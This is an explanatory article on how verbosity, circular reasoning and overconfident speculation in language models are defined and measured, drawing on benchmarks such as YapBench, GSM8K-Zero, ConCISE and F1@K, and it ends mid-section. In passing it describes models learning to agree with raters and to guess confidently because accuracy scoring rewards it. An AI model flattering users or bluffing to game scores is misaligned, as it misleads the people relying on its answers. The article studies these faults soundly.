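# Verbosity, circular reasoning and overconfident speculation in large language models: how they are documented and measured

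## What the three faults are, and how each differs from a wrong answer

A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text in response to a request. Researchers who test these models mostly check whether the answers are right, but a right answer can still have other faults. Verbosity is using far more words than the answer needs. Circular reasoning is supporting the answer with a reason that only restates it. Overconfident speculation is stating a guess as though it were known.

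In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count a response as a failure when it departs markedly from logical coherence, relevance to the context, or factual correctness. A circular answer fails on coherence, and padding fails, roughly, on relevance, even when every statement in the response is true.

### Verbosity

Verbosity is text that a writer could delete from an answer without removing anything the reader needs. A long answer is not necessarily verbose, since someone who asks how to wire a plug safely needs every step. To identify verbosity, a researcher needs a baseline to compare the answer with. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) use a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. For a question about the capital of France, that is one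 word. They argue that without such a baseline, a length count doesn't separate necessary content from padding.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, use an older and slightly different definition, under which a response is verbose if fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) could carry the same meaning. A digression, such as a true but unrequested paragraph on the history of Paris, is all surplus compared with the one-word answer, but not under the older definition, because deleting it would lose some meaning. The comparison with a minimal answer is closer to what users complain about.

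### Two things called circular reasoning

In logic, circular reasoning supports a conclusion with a premise that already assumes it, and is closely related to begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* takes an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, which argues that unlimited free speech must benefit the state because it serves the community's interest that everyone may say whatever they like. The premise restates the conclusion in different words. In a longer version, which Descartes described, two claims are each used to support the other: the Bible is credible because it is the word of God, and God exists because the Bible says so.

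Such arguments are logically valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premise is. The encyclopedia therefore classes the fault as epistemic, meaning that the argument gives a person who doubts the conclusion no reason to stop doubting it. Whether a premise begs the question can also depend on what is in dispute. For example, "Capital punishment is murder, so it is wrong" begs the question only because people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder.

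The other use of "circular reasoning" is recent. Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) applies the name to traces in which a model gets stuck and generates the same digits or statements over and over. It describes the repeated text as "a logical premise for its own recurrence", which sounds like the old fallacy, but its test counts repetition. A better name for this is a reasoning loop. A loop need not contain an argument, since the digits of a long division can repeat without supporting anything. Whately's sentence hardly repeats a word, so a program that searches for repeated text would miss it, though it would catch the long division.

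### Overconfident speculation

Overconfident speculation is a guess or weakly supported inference stated with more certainty than the evidence or the model's own reliability can justify. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) illustrates this with two invented sentences about sleep. In the first, some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair one kind of memory. In the second, sleep deprivation "without question" destroys the brain's ability to retain what it has learned, in every domain. No single body of evidence could justify the second sentence.

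The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives further cases. A model asked why one company wants to buy another, when neither has confirmed a reason, should not state a reason as fact. A model asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age should not say 127 when the estimates support only "over 100". The evidence is thin in both cases. In another example, the answer is definite but the model lacks it. A user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of characters that a fixed formula computes from the text. A model that has not memorised the hash and has no tool to compute it can only guess, and OpenAI rates an unqualified wrong hash as worse than a wrong hash preceded by "I believe".

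A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. More hedging is not always better. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, then no answer, then a hedged wrong answer, with a confident wrong answer last. It also faults a reply to the takeover question that says only that everything is speculation. The aim is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, about nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90 percent confidence should be true. It therefore often takes many answers to show whether a model is overconfident about facts it might or might not know.

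### One question, five answers

Suppose a user asks which planet spins backwards compared with most of the others, Venus or Mars, and why. A sound answer would be:

> Venus. Astronomers are not sure why. The leading ideas are a giant collision early in its history and tides in its thick atmosphere.

Here is the same answer with verbosity added:

> Great question! Planets rotate, and the direction of rotation can differ from one planet to another. Of the two planets you mention, Venus and Mars, the one that spins backwards is Venus. As for the reason Venus spins backwards, astronomers are not sure. The leading ideas are a giant collision early in its history and tides in its thick atmosphere. So, to sum up, Venus is the planet that spins backwards, and astronomers are still not sure of the reason.

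This answer is 80 words long, compared with 23 for the sound answer. Every sentence in it is true, and it still contains the sound answer, but readers have to search for it.

A circular version is shorter than the sound one:

> Venus. It spins backwards because it rotates in the opposite direction to most planets.

The clause after "because" is also true, but it only restates what spinning backwards means, so the user still doesn't know why it happens. Cutting the clause wouldn't answer the question either.

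Overconfident speculation can be shorter again:

> Venus. A giant collision early in its history reversed its spin.

That may even be what happened, but nobody yet has the evidence to state it as fact. If astronomers one day confirmed the collision, the same sentence would become a good answer.

The last version is wrong:

> I think it is Mars, but I may be confusing the two. I do not know the cause.

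The answer is wrong, because Mars rotates the same way as the Earth. But it has none of the three faults, since it is brief, doesn't repeat its claim as a reason, and expresses doubt. Whether "I think" expresses the right amount of doubt depends on how often the model is right when it writes that. If "Mars" replaces "Venus" in the three faulty versions, each keeps its fault and also becomes wrong. An answer can therefore have or lack each fault whether it is right or wrong.

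A fault can be logically independent of wrong answers and still be correlated with them. Zhang and colleagues call verbosity and performance "naturally independent", but found that the two were related in the models they tested. On questions with reference answers of at most three words, verbose replies were less accurate than concise ones, with a gap of 27.61 percent on a set of questions about research papers. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports the opposite pattern across models. Those that wrote longer legal answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7), even though the experts' complete reference answers averaged 536 words and the wordiest model wrote about 2,320. The two results don't really conflict, because the legal figure compares different models, and a more capable model may both know more and write more, while Zhang and colleagues compared short and long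 replies to short-answer questions.

The link between confidence and correctness appears to be weak. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 percent against 40.2 percent), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

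### How a model comes to write an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far and then picking one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. That objective rewards likely continuations and has no separate term for whether a reason supports a claim. Song and colleagues cite research that traces several reasoning failures to this objective.

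Preference training comes next. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers and is meant to predict what people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, strengthens whatever raises the score, including traits the raters never meant to reward. If longer answers score better at equal quality (length bias), the model learns to write more. It can also learn the raters' tastes in content. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this training among the sources of false but plausible statements, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

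Reasoning models get further training to write a long trace before they answer. In many products the user sees only the final answer or a summary, so repetition in the trace may take more time and money without giving users more to read.

Language models also do much of the grading. A judge model reads an answer, or a pair of answers, and returns a score or a preference. This is far cheaper than using a panel of people, but the judge's instructions can shape the result. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a verbosity rubric under which the judge compares an answer's actual length with the necessary length, but must never give a very long answer a 0 or a 1, so even a very long answer in which every line is necessary can't get a good score.

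### Why an accuracy score misses the faults

The usual test compares a model's final answer with a reference and awards one point or none. All four Venus answers would get the point. The honest Mars answer would get nothing, and so would "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right scores a quarter of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Accuracy scoring therefore overlooks overconfident speculation and also gives developers who want high scores a reason to train for it.

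Checking the steps as well as the answer catches some errors that checking the answer alone would miss. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) describes a model that miscalculated 25,913 as 26,047. A later step took the smaller of −69 and a large number based on the mistake, so the final answer was still right. The solution got full marks for answer accuracy but 0.6 for its steps. The audit instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tell a judge model to mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even when the final answer is correct. But they also tell it to ignore writing style, so padding doesn't count as a flaw. Unless the judge is strict about "unsupported", circular reasoning might pass too, since the step from premise to conclusion is valid.

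Good form does not guarantee a correct answer either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam and added a distracting passage to some of the questions. With the passage added, the chance of a correct answer fell from 0.622 to 0.491, but the responses were still well formed.

People and judge models agree much less when they label faults like these directly than when they judge whether an answer is correct. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had native speakers of eleven languages and a judge model assess the same transcripts of models solving mathematics problems. Their agreement on whether the answer was correct was 0.932, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Their agreement on whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it was only 0.093. Two sets of human raters reached 0.659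 with each other on the clear cases, so people could apply this label fairly consistently there. The judge model came close to that figure once it was given the same instructions as the humans.

The difficulty with dropped details probably carries over to the three faults, although dropping a detail is not one of them. A rater can look up whether an answer is correct, but must reconstruct an argument before deciding whether a premise already assumes the conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a similar pattern among expert annotators, who found failures easier to judge when they left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report. By that standard, verbosity should be the easiest of the three to label, since at least length can be counted, and circular reasoning the hardest. Hedges can also be counted, although their use varies with the language.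 In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 80 percent of GPT-4o's answers in Mandarin contained wording that strengthened the claim, compared with 42 percent in English.

Researchers study these faults in several ways. Some score answers against references, which works well where a short correct answer exists. Others make controlled edits, such as lengthening an answer without adding content to see whether its grade changes, and so can separate the effect of length from that of quality. Stress tests use tasks chosen to provoke a fault, so they show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often users encounter it. Studies of circular arguments rely mostly on annotators, who do not always agree. Calibration tests compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy over many questions. Other studies observe deployed models, where the requests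 are real but researchers cannot control what users ask and often have no reference answer to check against.

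## Measuring excess length when a short answer is enough

Verbosity is easiest to measure on prompts where hardly anyone would dispute what a short answer looks like. Borisov and colleagues collected 304 such prompts, all in English, for YapBench, a test they released in January 2026. They wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt, and they rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum.

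Sixty of the prompts have little or no content, such as "help", a row of dots or the number 42. The minimal answer to these is a brief request for clarification, or an acknowledgement if the message is something like "thanks". Another 126 are factual questions with a single short answer, such as who wrote *1984*. The remaining 118 ask for one line of code or a single command, such as one to count the lines in a file.

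### Scoring the extra characters

YapScore is the number of characters a response has beyond the minimal answer:

> YapScore = max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer)

Borisov and colleagues measure excess length as the number of characters a response has beyond the minimal answer. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the minimal answer is "0", so a 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about pressure and impurities scores 146. A response shorter than the minimal answer scores 0. The researchers count characters because models split text into tokens differently. They exclude formatting marks, and also the reasoning trace when the provider reports it separately.

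A model's YapIndex is the average of its median YapScores in the three categories. For gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the medians are 18, 36 and 14, so its YapIndex is (18 + 36 + 14) / 3 = 22.7. That is the best score of the 76 models tested. The worst, 1,427, belongs to GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
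| gpt-3.5-turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

How wordy a model is compared with others often varies by category. GPT-5 adds less to a factual answer than any other model, but it responds to unclear messages at length. Grok 4 gives a command with almost no extra text but writes a paragraph when asked about a capital city, while GPT-4o does roughly the reverse. A model's average therefore depends on how the categories are weighted. The 60 unclear messages count as much as the 126 factual questions. Weighting each category by its number of prompts would lower GPT-5's index from 101 to about 65.

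Small differences in the table matter little to a reader. Writing "The capital of France is Paris." instead of "Paris" adds 26 characters, so a median excess of 36 or 50 characters on factual questions is about one full sentence. A median of several hundred matters more, because it amounts to several extra sentences. For example, when asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 also covered the contaminated dish, the Oxford team, wartime production and the Nobel Prize.

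Newer models score slightly worse. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex is 0.21, so date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. With so few models, a correlation of that size would appear by chance more than one time in ten if there were no trend. Total output has grown much faster. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about fivefold a year for reasoning models and 2.2-fold for others. Those estimates count all text, whether needed or not, so they are compatible with a weak trend in excess length.

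The table Borisov and colleagues published stops at the end of 2025, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 among its latest entries, so its ranking is out of date for anyone choosing a model in late 2026. They keep a live leaderboard for newer models.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode has no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. It halved DeepSeek-V3.2's index, from 426.2 to 215, tripled Qwen-Plus's, from 267.3 to 800.3, and barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's. The reasoning trace can be long even when the answer is short. Given only the digit "1", Olmo-3.1-32B-Think wrote several hundred words of reasoning about what the user might want and then a one-line offer of help, which is a nearly perfect response under YapBench's rules.

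### A perfect score for a wrong answer

YapBench does not check whether answers are correct. If a model says that the capital of Australia is "Sydney", it scores 0, the best possible result, because its answer is two characters shorter than the minimal answer, "Canberra". An empty reply would also score 0. Borisov and colleagues omitted the check because they consider the factual and coding prompts trivial for essentially any model trained to follow instructions. Models probably do get most of the initial answers right, but the extra text can also contain errors. In one of the paper's own examples, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet and gives its diameter as 4,879 km, but then adds that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. YapScore counts that false sentence only as excess length.

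YapBench's minimal answers to unclear messages are also more debatable than its other minimal answers. When a user typed "1", DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning trace included the option of asking for clarification, but the model settled on "I'll assume the user wants information about the number 1" and produced a short lecture on it. Few people would want that lecture, but someone who types "it doesn't work" might be glad of a reply that lists the details to send, and most of that list would count as excess under YapBench.

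A model could also do well on the benchmark by being brief everywhere, including where brevity is harmful. The first version has no tasks where detail helps, such as teaching or step-by-step instructions, but Borisov and colleagues plan to add some as a control.

### Wordy replies to hard questions

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper linked wordy replies with lower accuracy, gave 14 models hard questions with reference answers of one to three words. They told the models to reply as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. Most of the questions depended on a long text, such as a research paper in the Qasper dataset or a whole book or film script in NarrativeQA, where the texts averaged 70,340 words. The researchers called any reply longer than three tokens "verbosity compensation", by analogy with people who ramble when they are unsure.

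All 14 models gave some replies that were longer than needed. Llama-3-70B did so least often, in 13.62 percent of replies on average. The paper's abstract gives a rate of 50.4 percent for GPT-4, but that figure is for GPT-4o on NarrativeQA alone. GPT-4o averaged 29.39 percent over the five datasets.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the excess into five types:

- ambiguity, as in "It is very large" when the question was how big a dataset is and the answer was 3029
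- repeating the question, as in "Pistacia has more species"
- enumerating, as in "Pig, donkey, rabbit" for the costumes some teenagers had to wear (they were bunny costumes)
- needless detail, such as a sprinter's time after the name
- needless formatting, such as quotation marks.

They drew these types only from wordy replies that were at least partly wrong, so the list doesn't describe wordiness in correct answers. The first type is hardly verbosity. "It is very large" exceeds three tokens, but it is an evasive answer, and deleting words from it would not produce 3029.

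To compare the wordy replies with the concise ones, they used recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that appear in the reply. If the reference is "bunny costumes", then "bunny" has a recall of 50 percent and "they wear bunny costumes and masks" has 100 percent. Extra words can't lower recall, so the measure if anything favours long replies. Their difference formula is:

> Δ = average recall of concise replies − average recall of wordy replies

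Llama-3-70B's average recall on Qasper was 55.79 for concise replies and 28.19 for wordy ones. The gap, Δ, was 27.61 points after rounding, the largest in the study. A model with low recall has little room for a large gap, so Zhang and colleagues also divide Δ by the model's average recall on all replies, which here gives 27.61 / 51.97, or 0.53. Averaged over the 14 models, the gap ranged from 8.65 points on LongBench, another set of questions about long texts, to 20.34 on Qasper. Wordy replies sometimes had higher recall than concise ones, as with Claude 3 Haiku on LongBench, where the difference was 9.15 points.

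The three-token rule was crude because it flagged correct answers that needed a fourth token. The published version of *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025) replaced it with a judge model that was given the question, the reply and the reference. Its labels matched human ones on 93 of 100 samples. The average gap on Qasper fell to 13.48 points and the largest to 24.12, and the gap for the small model Gemma-7B went from 17.01 to −1.52. The better detector does not explain all of these changes, because average recall over all replies changed as well. For the Mixtral model on LongBench, it dropped from 39.93 to 3.40, which looks like a fault in the data.

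### Uncertainty, and a cascade of models

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models write more because they are uncertain. They tested this in three open models by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model assigned low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. They couldn't see those probabilities for the closed model, so they sampled several replies to the same question and measured how much the replies differed. In all four models, longer replies were associated with more uncertainty, which rose sharply at around three tokens.

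They also suggest how this might happen. When a model is confident about a number, that number is the most likely first token. When it is uncertain, many tokens have similar probabilities, and it may begin with a safe one such as "Average". That word alone doesn't answer the question, so the model has to continue with a longer phrase.

The proposed remedy is a cascade of models ordered from weakest to strongest. The weakest answers first. If the detector flags its reply as wordy, the program discards the reply and tries the next model, until a reply passes or no models remain. With Mistral-7B followed by GPT-4o, the share of wordy replies on Qasper fell from 63.81 percent for Mistral alone to 16.60 percent. (The abstract gives 16.16 percent, which is the average over all five datasets.) The cascade replaces Mistral's wordy replies with GPT-4o's but doesn't make Mistral itself briefer, so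 any improvement in accuracy may come from GPT-4o being the stronger model.

### Do the extra words cause the errors?

Hard questions could cause both the wordiness and the errors. A model that can't find a figure in a long paper will probably answer incorrectly, and it may also fill the gap with vague text. In that case, shortening the answer wouldn't correct it.

The cascade results allow a rough check of whether different models are wordy on the same questions. On a set of questions whose answers lie in the middle of 30 documents, Gemma-2-9B was wordy 27.07 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 11.95 percent. If the two models' wordiness were independent, both would be wordy on about 3.2 percent of the questions. A cascade of the two gives a wordy reply only when both models are wordy, and that happened on 8.29 percent. The same calculation gives an overlap above chance in 13 of the 15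 combinations of model pair and dataset, so something about the questions makes different models wordy. Difficulty is the obvious candidate, although some questions may just invite a longer phrase.

Length can still be a useful sign of error, whatever causes it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. But to find out whether the extra words make answers worse, researchers have to vary the length while keeping the questions the same.

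### Needless arithmetic

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, came close to such a test by making the questions easy. They removed the final question from each school word problem in the GSM8K dataset and had ChatGPT write a new one whose answer already appears in the text. In one problem, a sea monster has eaten 847 people in three hundred years, on ships that keep getting bigger. The new question is how many people it has eaten in that time. ChatGPT calculated a series of doublings and answered about 2 × 10^90.

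The resulting dataset, GSM8K-Zero, has 2,978 questions. Since none should need a calculation, Chiang and Lee count a reply as redundant if it contains a sign such as ×, + or =. This check is easy to automate but misses padding in plain words. GPT-4 calculated needlessly in 11.7 percent of its replies, ChatGPT in 47.1 percent and the three Llama-2 models in more than 80 percent.

Replies with calculations were also wrong more often. ChatGPT was right 96.6 percent of the time without a calculation and 60.7 percent with one. Some of that gap comes from faulty questions. Chiang and Lee estimate that about 15 percent of the questions are invalid, for example because they are ambiguous or do need a calculation, and these were more common among ChatGPT's wrong answers. If every invalid question were one that ChatGPT answered wrongly with a calculation, removing them would shrink its gap from 36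 percentage points to about 8, while Llama-2-70B's gap would still be about 31.

One model, Google's PaLM, had almost the same accuracy with and without calculations. It often gave the number first and calculated afterwards, when the calculation could no longer change the answer. The padding in many YapBench replies likewise doesn't harm the answer, because it comes afterwards. For example, the model names Jupiter, then lists its moons or its diameter.

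Chiang and Lee then repeated the test, adding one sentence that allowed the model to skip the steps if the question was simple enough. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Model | Needless calculation | With permission to skip | Correct | With permission to skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1 | 25.7 | 79.7 | 83.6 |
| Claude 2 | 74.7 | 40.7 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.3 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 73.3 |
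| Llama-2-13B | 88.3 | 45.8 | 39.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 88.6 | 32.7 | 41.4 | 68.3 |

This is better evidence than the comparison between long and short replies, because the questions are the same in both conditions. The Llama models calculated less and answered far more questions correctly. Claude 2 also calculated much less, but its accuracy didn't change, so its extra steps seem to have been mostly harmless.

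Even Llama's unneeded arithmetic may have come from misreading the question. In one example, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the question is how many slices a large pizza has. Llama-2-70B correctly calculates that Albert can eat 48 slices, which answers the question that would normally follow such a story. The added sentence may have helped by directing the model back to the actual question.

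### Shorter replies to the same questions in 2026

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, makes a stronger causal claim. Hakim picked the 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which small models beat large ones by more than five points. Four large models then answered them again with an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for mathematics. Their accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent, while that of three small models fell by 3.1 points. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the large models scored 61.7 percent, so some working still helped.

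Brevity may not have produced the whole gain of 26.3 points. Hakim chose the problems because large models did badly on them, so almost any change of prompt had more room to help than to hurt, and the experiment did not include the other 1,370 problems. The scoring could also have favoured the brief prompt. For multiple-choice questions, a program marked a reply wrong if it could not find the letter of the chosen option. The brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation, whereas the ordinary prompt just ended with "Answer:". Under the ordinary prompt, a large model could therefore explain the right option without giving its letter and score nothing.

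The results on Hakim's yes-or-no questions fit this suspicion. The ordinary prompt for these questions already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt did not narrow the gap between small and large models (it went from 23.5 to 24.3 points). Hakim attributes this to reading comprehension needing some elaboration. That may be right, but the fixed format would explain the result equally well. Hakim checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the program had extracted 98.5 percent of the answers correctly. Extraction failures could still be more common on the 115 problems, because a problem can get onto that list when extraction fails mostly for large models.

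Another approach is to examine a single reasoning trace, which holds the question and the model fixed. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces at every line break and made the model answer from the part before each cut. They mostly used questions about pictures and diagrams. When a model has the right answer at some cut, they call the reasoning after it "verbose overthinking" if the final answer is still right and "harmful overthinking" if the final answer is wrong.

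Both kinds occurred in every model. On one multiple-choice test, the model MM-Eureka finished with the right answer on 76.4 percent of the questions, and on another 9.6 percent it reached the right answer but then abandoned it. Harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24 percent, compared with 11 percent on multiple-choice questions). Lucky guesses should be rarer without options, which suggests that the abandoned answers were not just lucky guesses by a model wavering between four options.

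More text can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but writing less can also lower accuracy. The model R1-VL scored 26.2 percent on a visual mathematics test without any reasoning and 52.8 percent with its full reasoning trace. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised the score to 68.5 percent, but that requires knowing the right answer in advance. Caldarella and colleagues tried practical methods of stopping early, which removed up to half of the harmless surplus text but did not reduce the harmful surplus.

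The amount of surplus reasoning is also a poor indicator of how much harm it does. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured overthinking in six models. Overthinking was highest on mathematics problems from the MATH500 set, at 78.8 percent on the paper's measure, but lowered accuracy there by only 1.83 points. On graduate-level science questions, it was 61.4 percent and lowered accuracy by 16.98 points.

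### When brevity makes answers worse

*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, found that most models spread more misinformation when told to answer concisely. Language models graded the answers, and such judges tend to prefer longer ones, so the researchers checked 50 concise and 50 ordinary cases by hand. They found three grading errors in each group, so a preference for longer answers probably doesn't explain the result. One likely reason is that correcting a false belief takes more words than going along with it. YapBench has no questions of this kind yet, but Borisov and colleagues plan to add some.

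How a response is shortened also affects its quality. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a method that makes a model more likely to stop as its response grows, but first checks that the response is structurally complete. The shortened responses scored 8.04 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 for the originals. Responses simply cut off at the same length scored 6.46. The method still lowered quality slightly, so it presumably removed some useful content.

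Neither YapBench nor the tests of verbosity compensation measure excess length on questions that deserve long answers. In *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, among the shortest of any model but still nearly twice the length of the experts' answers. Judging from a reading of the models' answers, most of the extra length came from headings, background and points that nobody contested. Measuring how many of those 990 words a client could do without would require a minimal sufficient answer to a legal research question, and lawyers would find that much harder to agree on than the minimal answer to a simple factual question, such as the capital of Australia.

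## Measuring redundancy in answers that should be long

A legal memo, a lesson or an explanation of a diagnosis has no single shortest version that everyone would accept, so researchers can't score it against a minimal sufficient answer as Borisov and colleagues do. They can instead shorten the answer and see how much of its content remains, count its claims, or compare it with a list of what it should contain.

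### Shortening the answer

If a text can lose half its words and keep its meaning, about half of it was probably padding. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a score in *ConCISE*. A language model receives a question and an answer and writes three shorter versions of the answer: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy without the non-essential words. A model then checks whether each version keeps the core meaning and every named entity, such as a place or a date. The score compares the length of the three versions with that of the original:

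> ConCISE = (words in summary + words in selection + words in pruned copy) / (3 × words in original)

A score of 1 means that nothing could be cut. If a model shortens an 80-word answer to 20, 30 and 28 words, the score is 78 / 240, or about 0.33. The paper's definitions of its symbols would reverse the scale, but its reported results only make sense if 1 means no redundancy. The paper doesn't explain how a failed check affects the score.

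To test ConCISE, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded version of each, with filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people rated the answers from 1 (very verbose) to 5 (very concise). The rank correlation between ConCISE and these ratings was between 0.473 and 0.628, depending on which model was used to compute ConCISE. Asking a GPT model to rate conciseness from 0 to 10 gave a correlation of −0.108, so its ratings did not track the human ones. When people compared two answers, ConCISE agreed with them about which was more concise 90 to 94 percent of the time.

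A plain word count might have done as well. GPT-4o was instructed to make the padded answers notably longer, so the shorter of an answer and its padded version is almost certain to be the more concise. The paper doesn't report how often a word count agrees with the raters. The test also has no separate group of answers that are long because they are thorough, which would be the hard ones to judge.

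Useful detail can be compressible too. A summary of a 40-page report might fit on one page even if the reader needed all 40, and whether that page keeps the "core meaning" depends on how much of the detail is core. ConCISE can also miss redundant text. Borisov and colleagues object that it uses the original answer as its own reference, so a shortened version has to keep even the names and dates in an unrequested digression to pass the check.

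### Repetition between paragraphs

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measures repetition in long reports written by deep research systems, which search the web and read many pages before writing. These systems often reuse material from the same source in several sections, with slightly different wording. A judge model that reads the whole report tends to miss this, so Fan and colleagues show it two paragraphs at a time. The judge scores each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no overlap, and the report's score is the average over the pairs.

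Three experts also scored 120 reports, and the judge's redundancy scores differed from theirs by 0.31 points on average. But the researchers had revised the judge's instructions until its scores on those same reports came close to the experts', so the difference could be larger on new reports.

Averaging can also hide repetition. A report with 40 paragraphs has 780 pairs. If one paragraph is a copy of another and nothing else overlaps, one pair scores 0 and the rest score 4, which gives an average of 3.995. Because the number of pairs grows quickly, Fan and colleagues scored at most 30 per report, and a random 30 would include the copied pair only about 4 percent of the time. A low score is therefore good evidence of repetition throughout a report, but a report with a duplicated section may still score high.

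### Counting claims

Claim counting starts from the content instead of the wording. A program splits an answer into short factual claims and checks each one against a source such as search results. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. Precision alone rewards saying very little, because an answer with a single true claim scores perfectly, so researchers combine it with recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target, K. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced the combined score, F1@K, in 2024 with a fact-checking method called SAFE. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) adopted it in *VERISCORE*:

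> precision = supported claims / all claims
>
> recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

Suppose a user asks for a description of the moons of Mars, and K is 6. A thorough answer might be:

> Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. Asaph Hall discovered both in 1877. Phobos is the larger and circles Mars in under eight hours, while Deimos takes about 30. Phobos is slowly spiralling towards the planet.

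A padded one might be:

> Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. Phobos is one of the moons of Mars, and Deimos is the other. Asaph Hall discovered both in 1877, so astronomers have known of both since 1877. In short, Phobos and Deimos are the two moons of Mars.

The thorough answer makes six true claims in 36 words, so its precision, recall and F1@6 are all 1. The padded answer takes 45 words to give two facts, the names of the moons and their discovery. If the program counts each fact once, the padded answer's precision is 1, its recall is 2/6 and its F1@6 is 0.5, which seems fair. But a program that counts each restatement as a new claim can find six claims in the padded answer, which then also scores 1. With that program, the thorough answer would score lower than the padded one, at 0.83, if it had wrongly put Deimos's orbit at 20 hours.

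Song, Kim and Iyyer give an example of such double counting from SAFE's output, in which four claims overlap: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. *FactReasoner* (2025) notes that the formulas for precision and recall assume that claims neither overlap nor conflict.

Song, Kim and Iyyer's program extracts only claims that a search could verify, and it reads the neighbouring sentences for context. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93 percent of comparisons. F1@K, the score computed from these claims, can penalise an answer for having too little content but not for having too many words. An opening like "Great question!" contains no verifiable claim, so it doesn't lower the score. In an answer about Phobos, a true sentence about the diameter of Mars counts as much as one about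 Phobos. Once an answer has K supported claims, adding more true ones doesn't change the score.

The score depends heavily on the choice of K. Song, Kim and Iyyer set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. If every model became wordier, K would rise, and an answer that used to count as complete would start to look incomplete. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a K of 100 and asks models for as many details and examples as possible. With that target, the thorough answer about the moons would score 0.11. This is reasonable if the user wants everything there is to know, but not if they want a short description.

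### Listing the facts an answer should include

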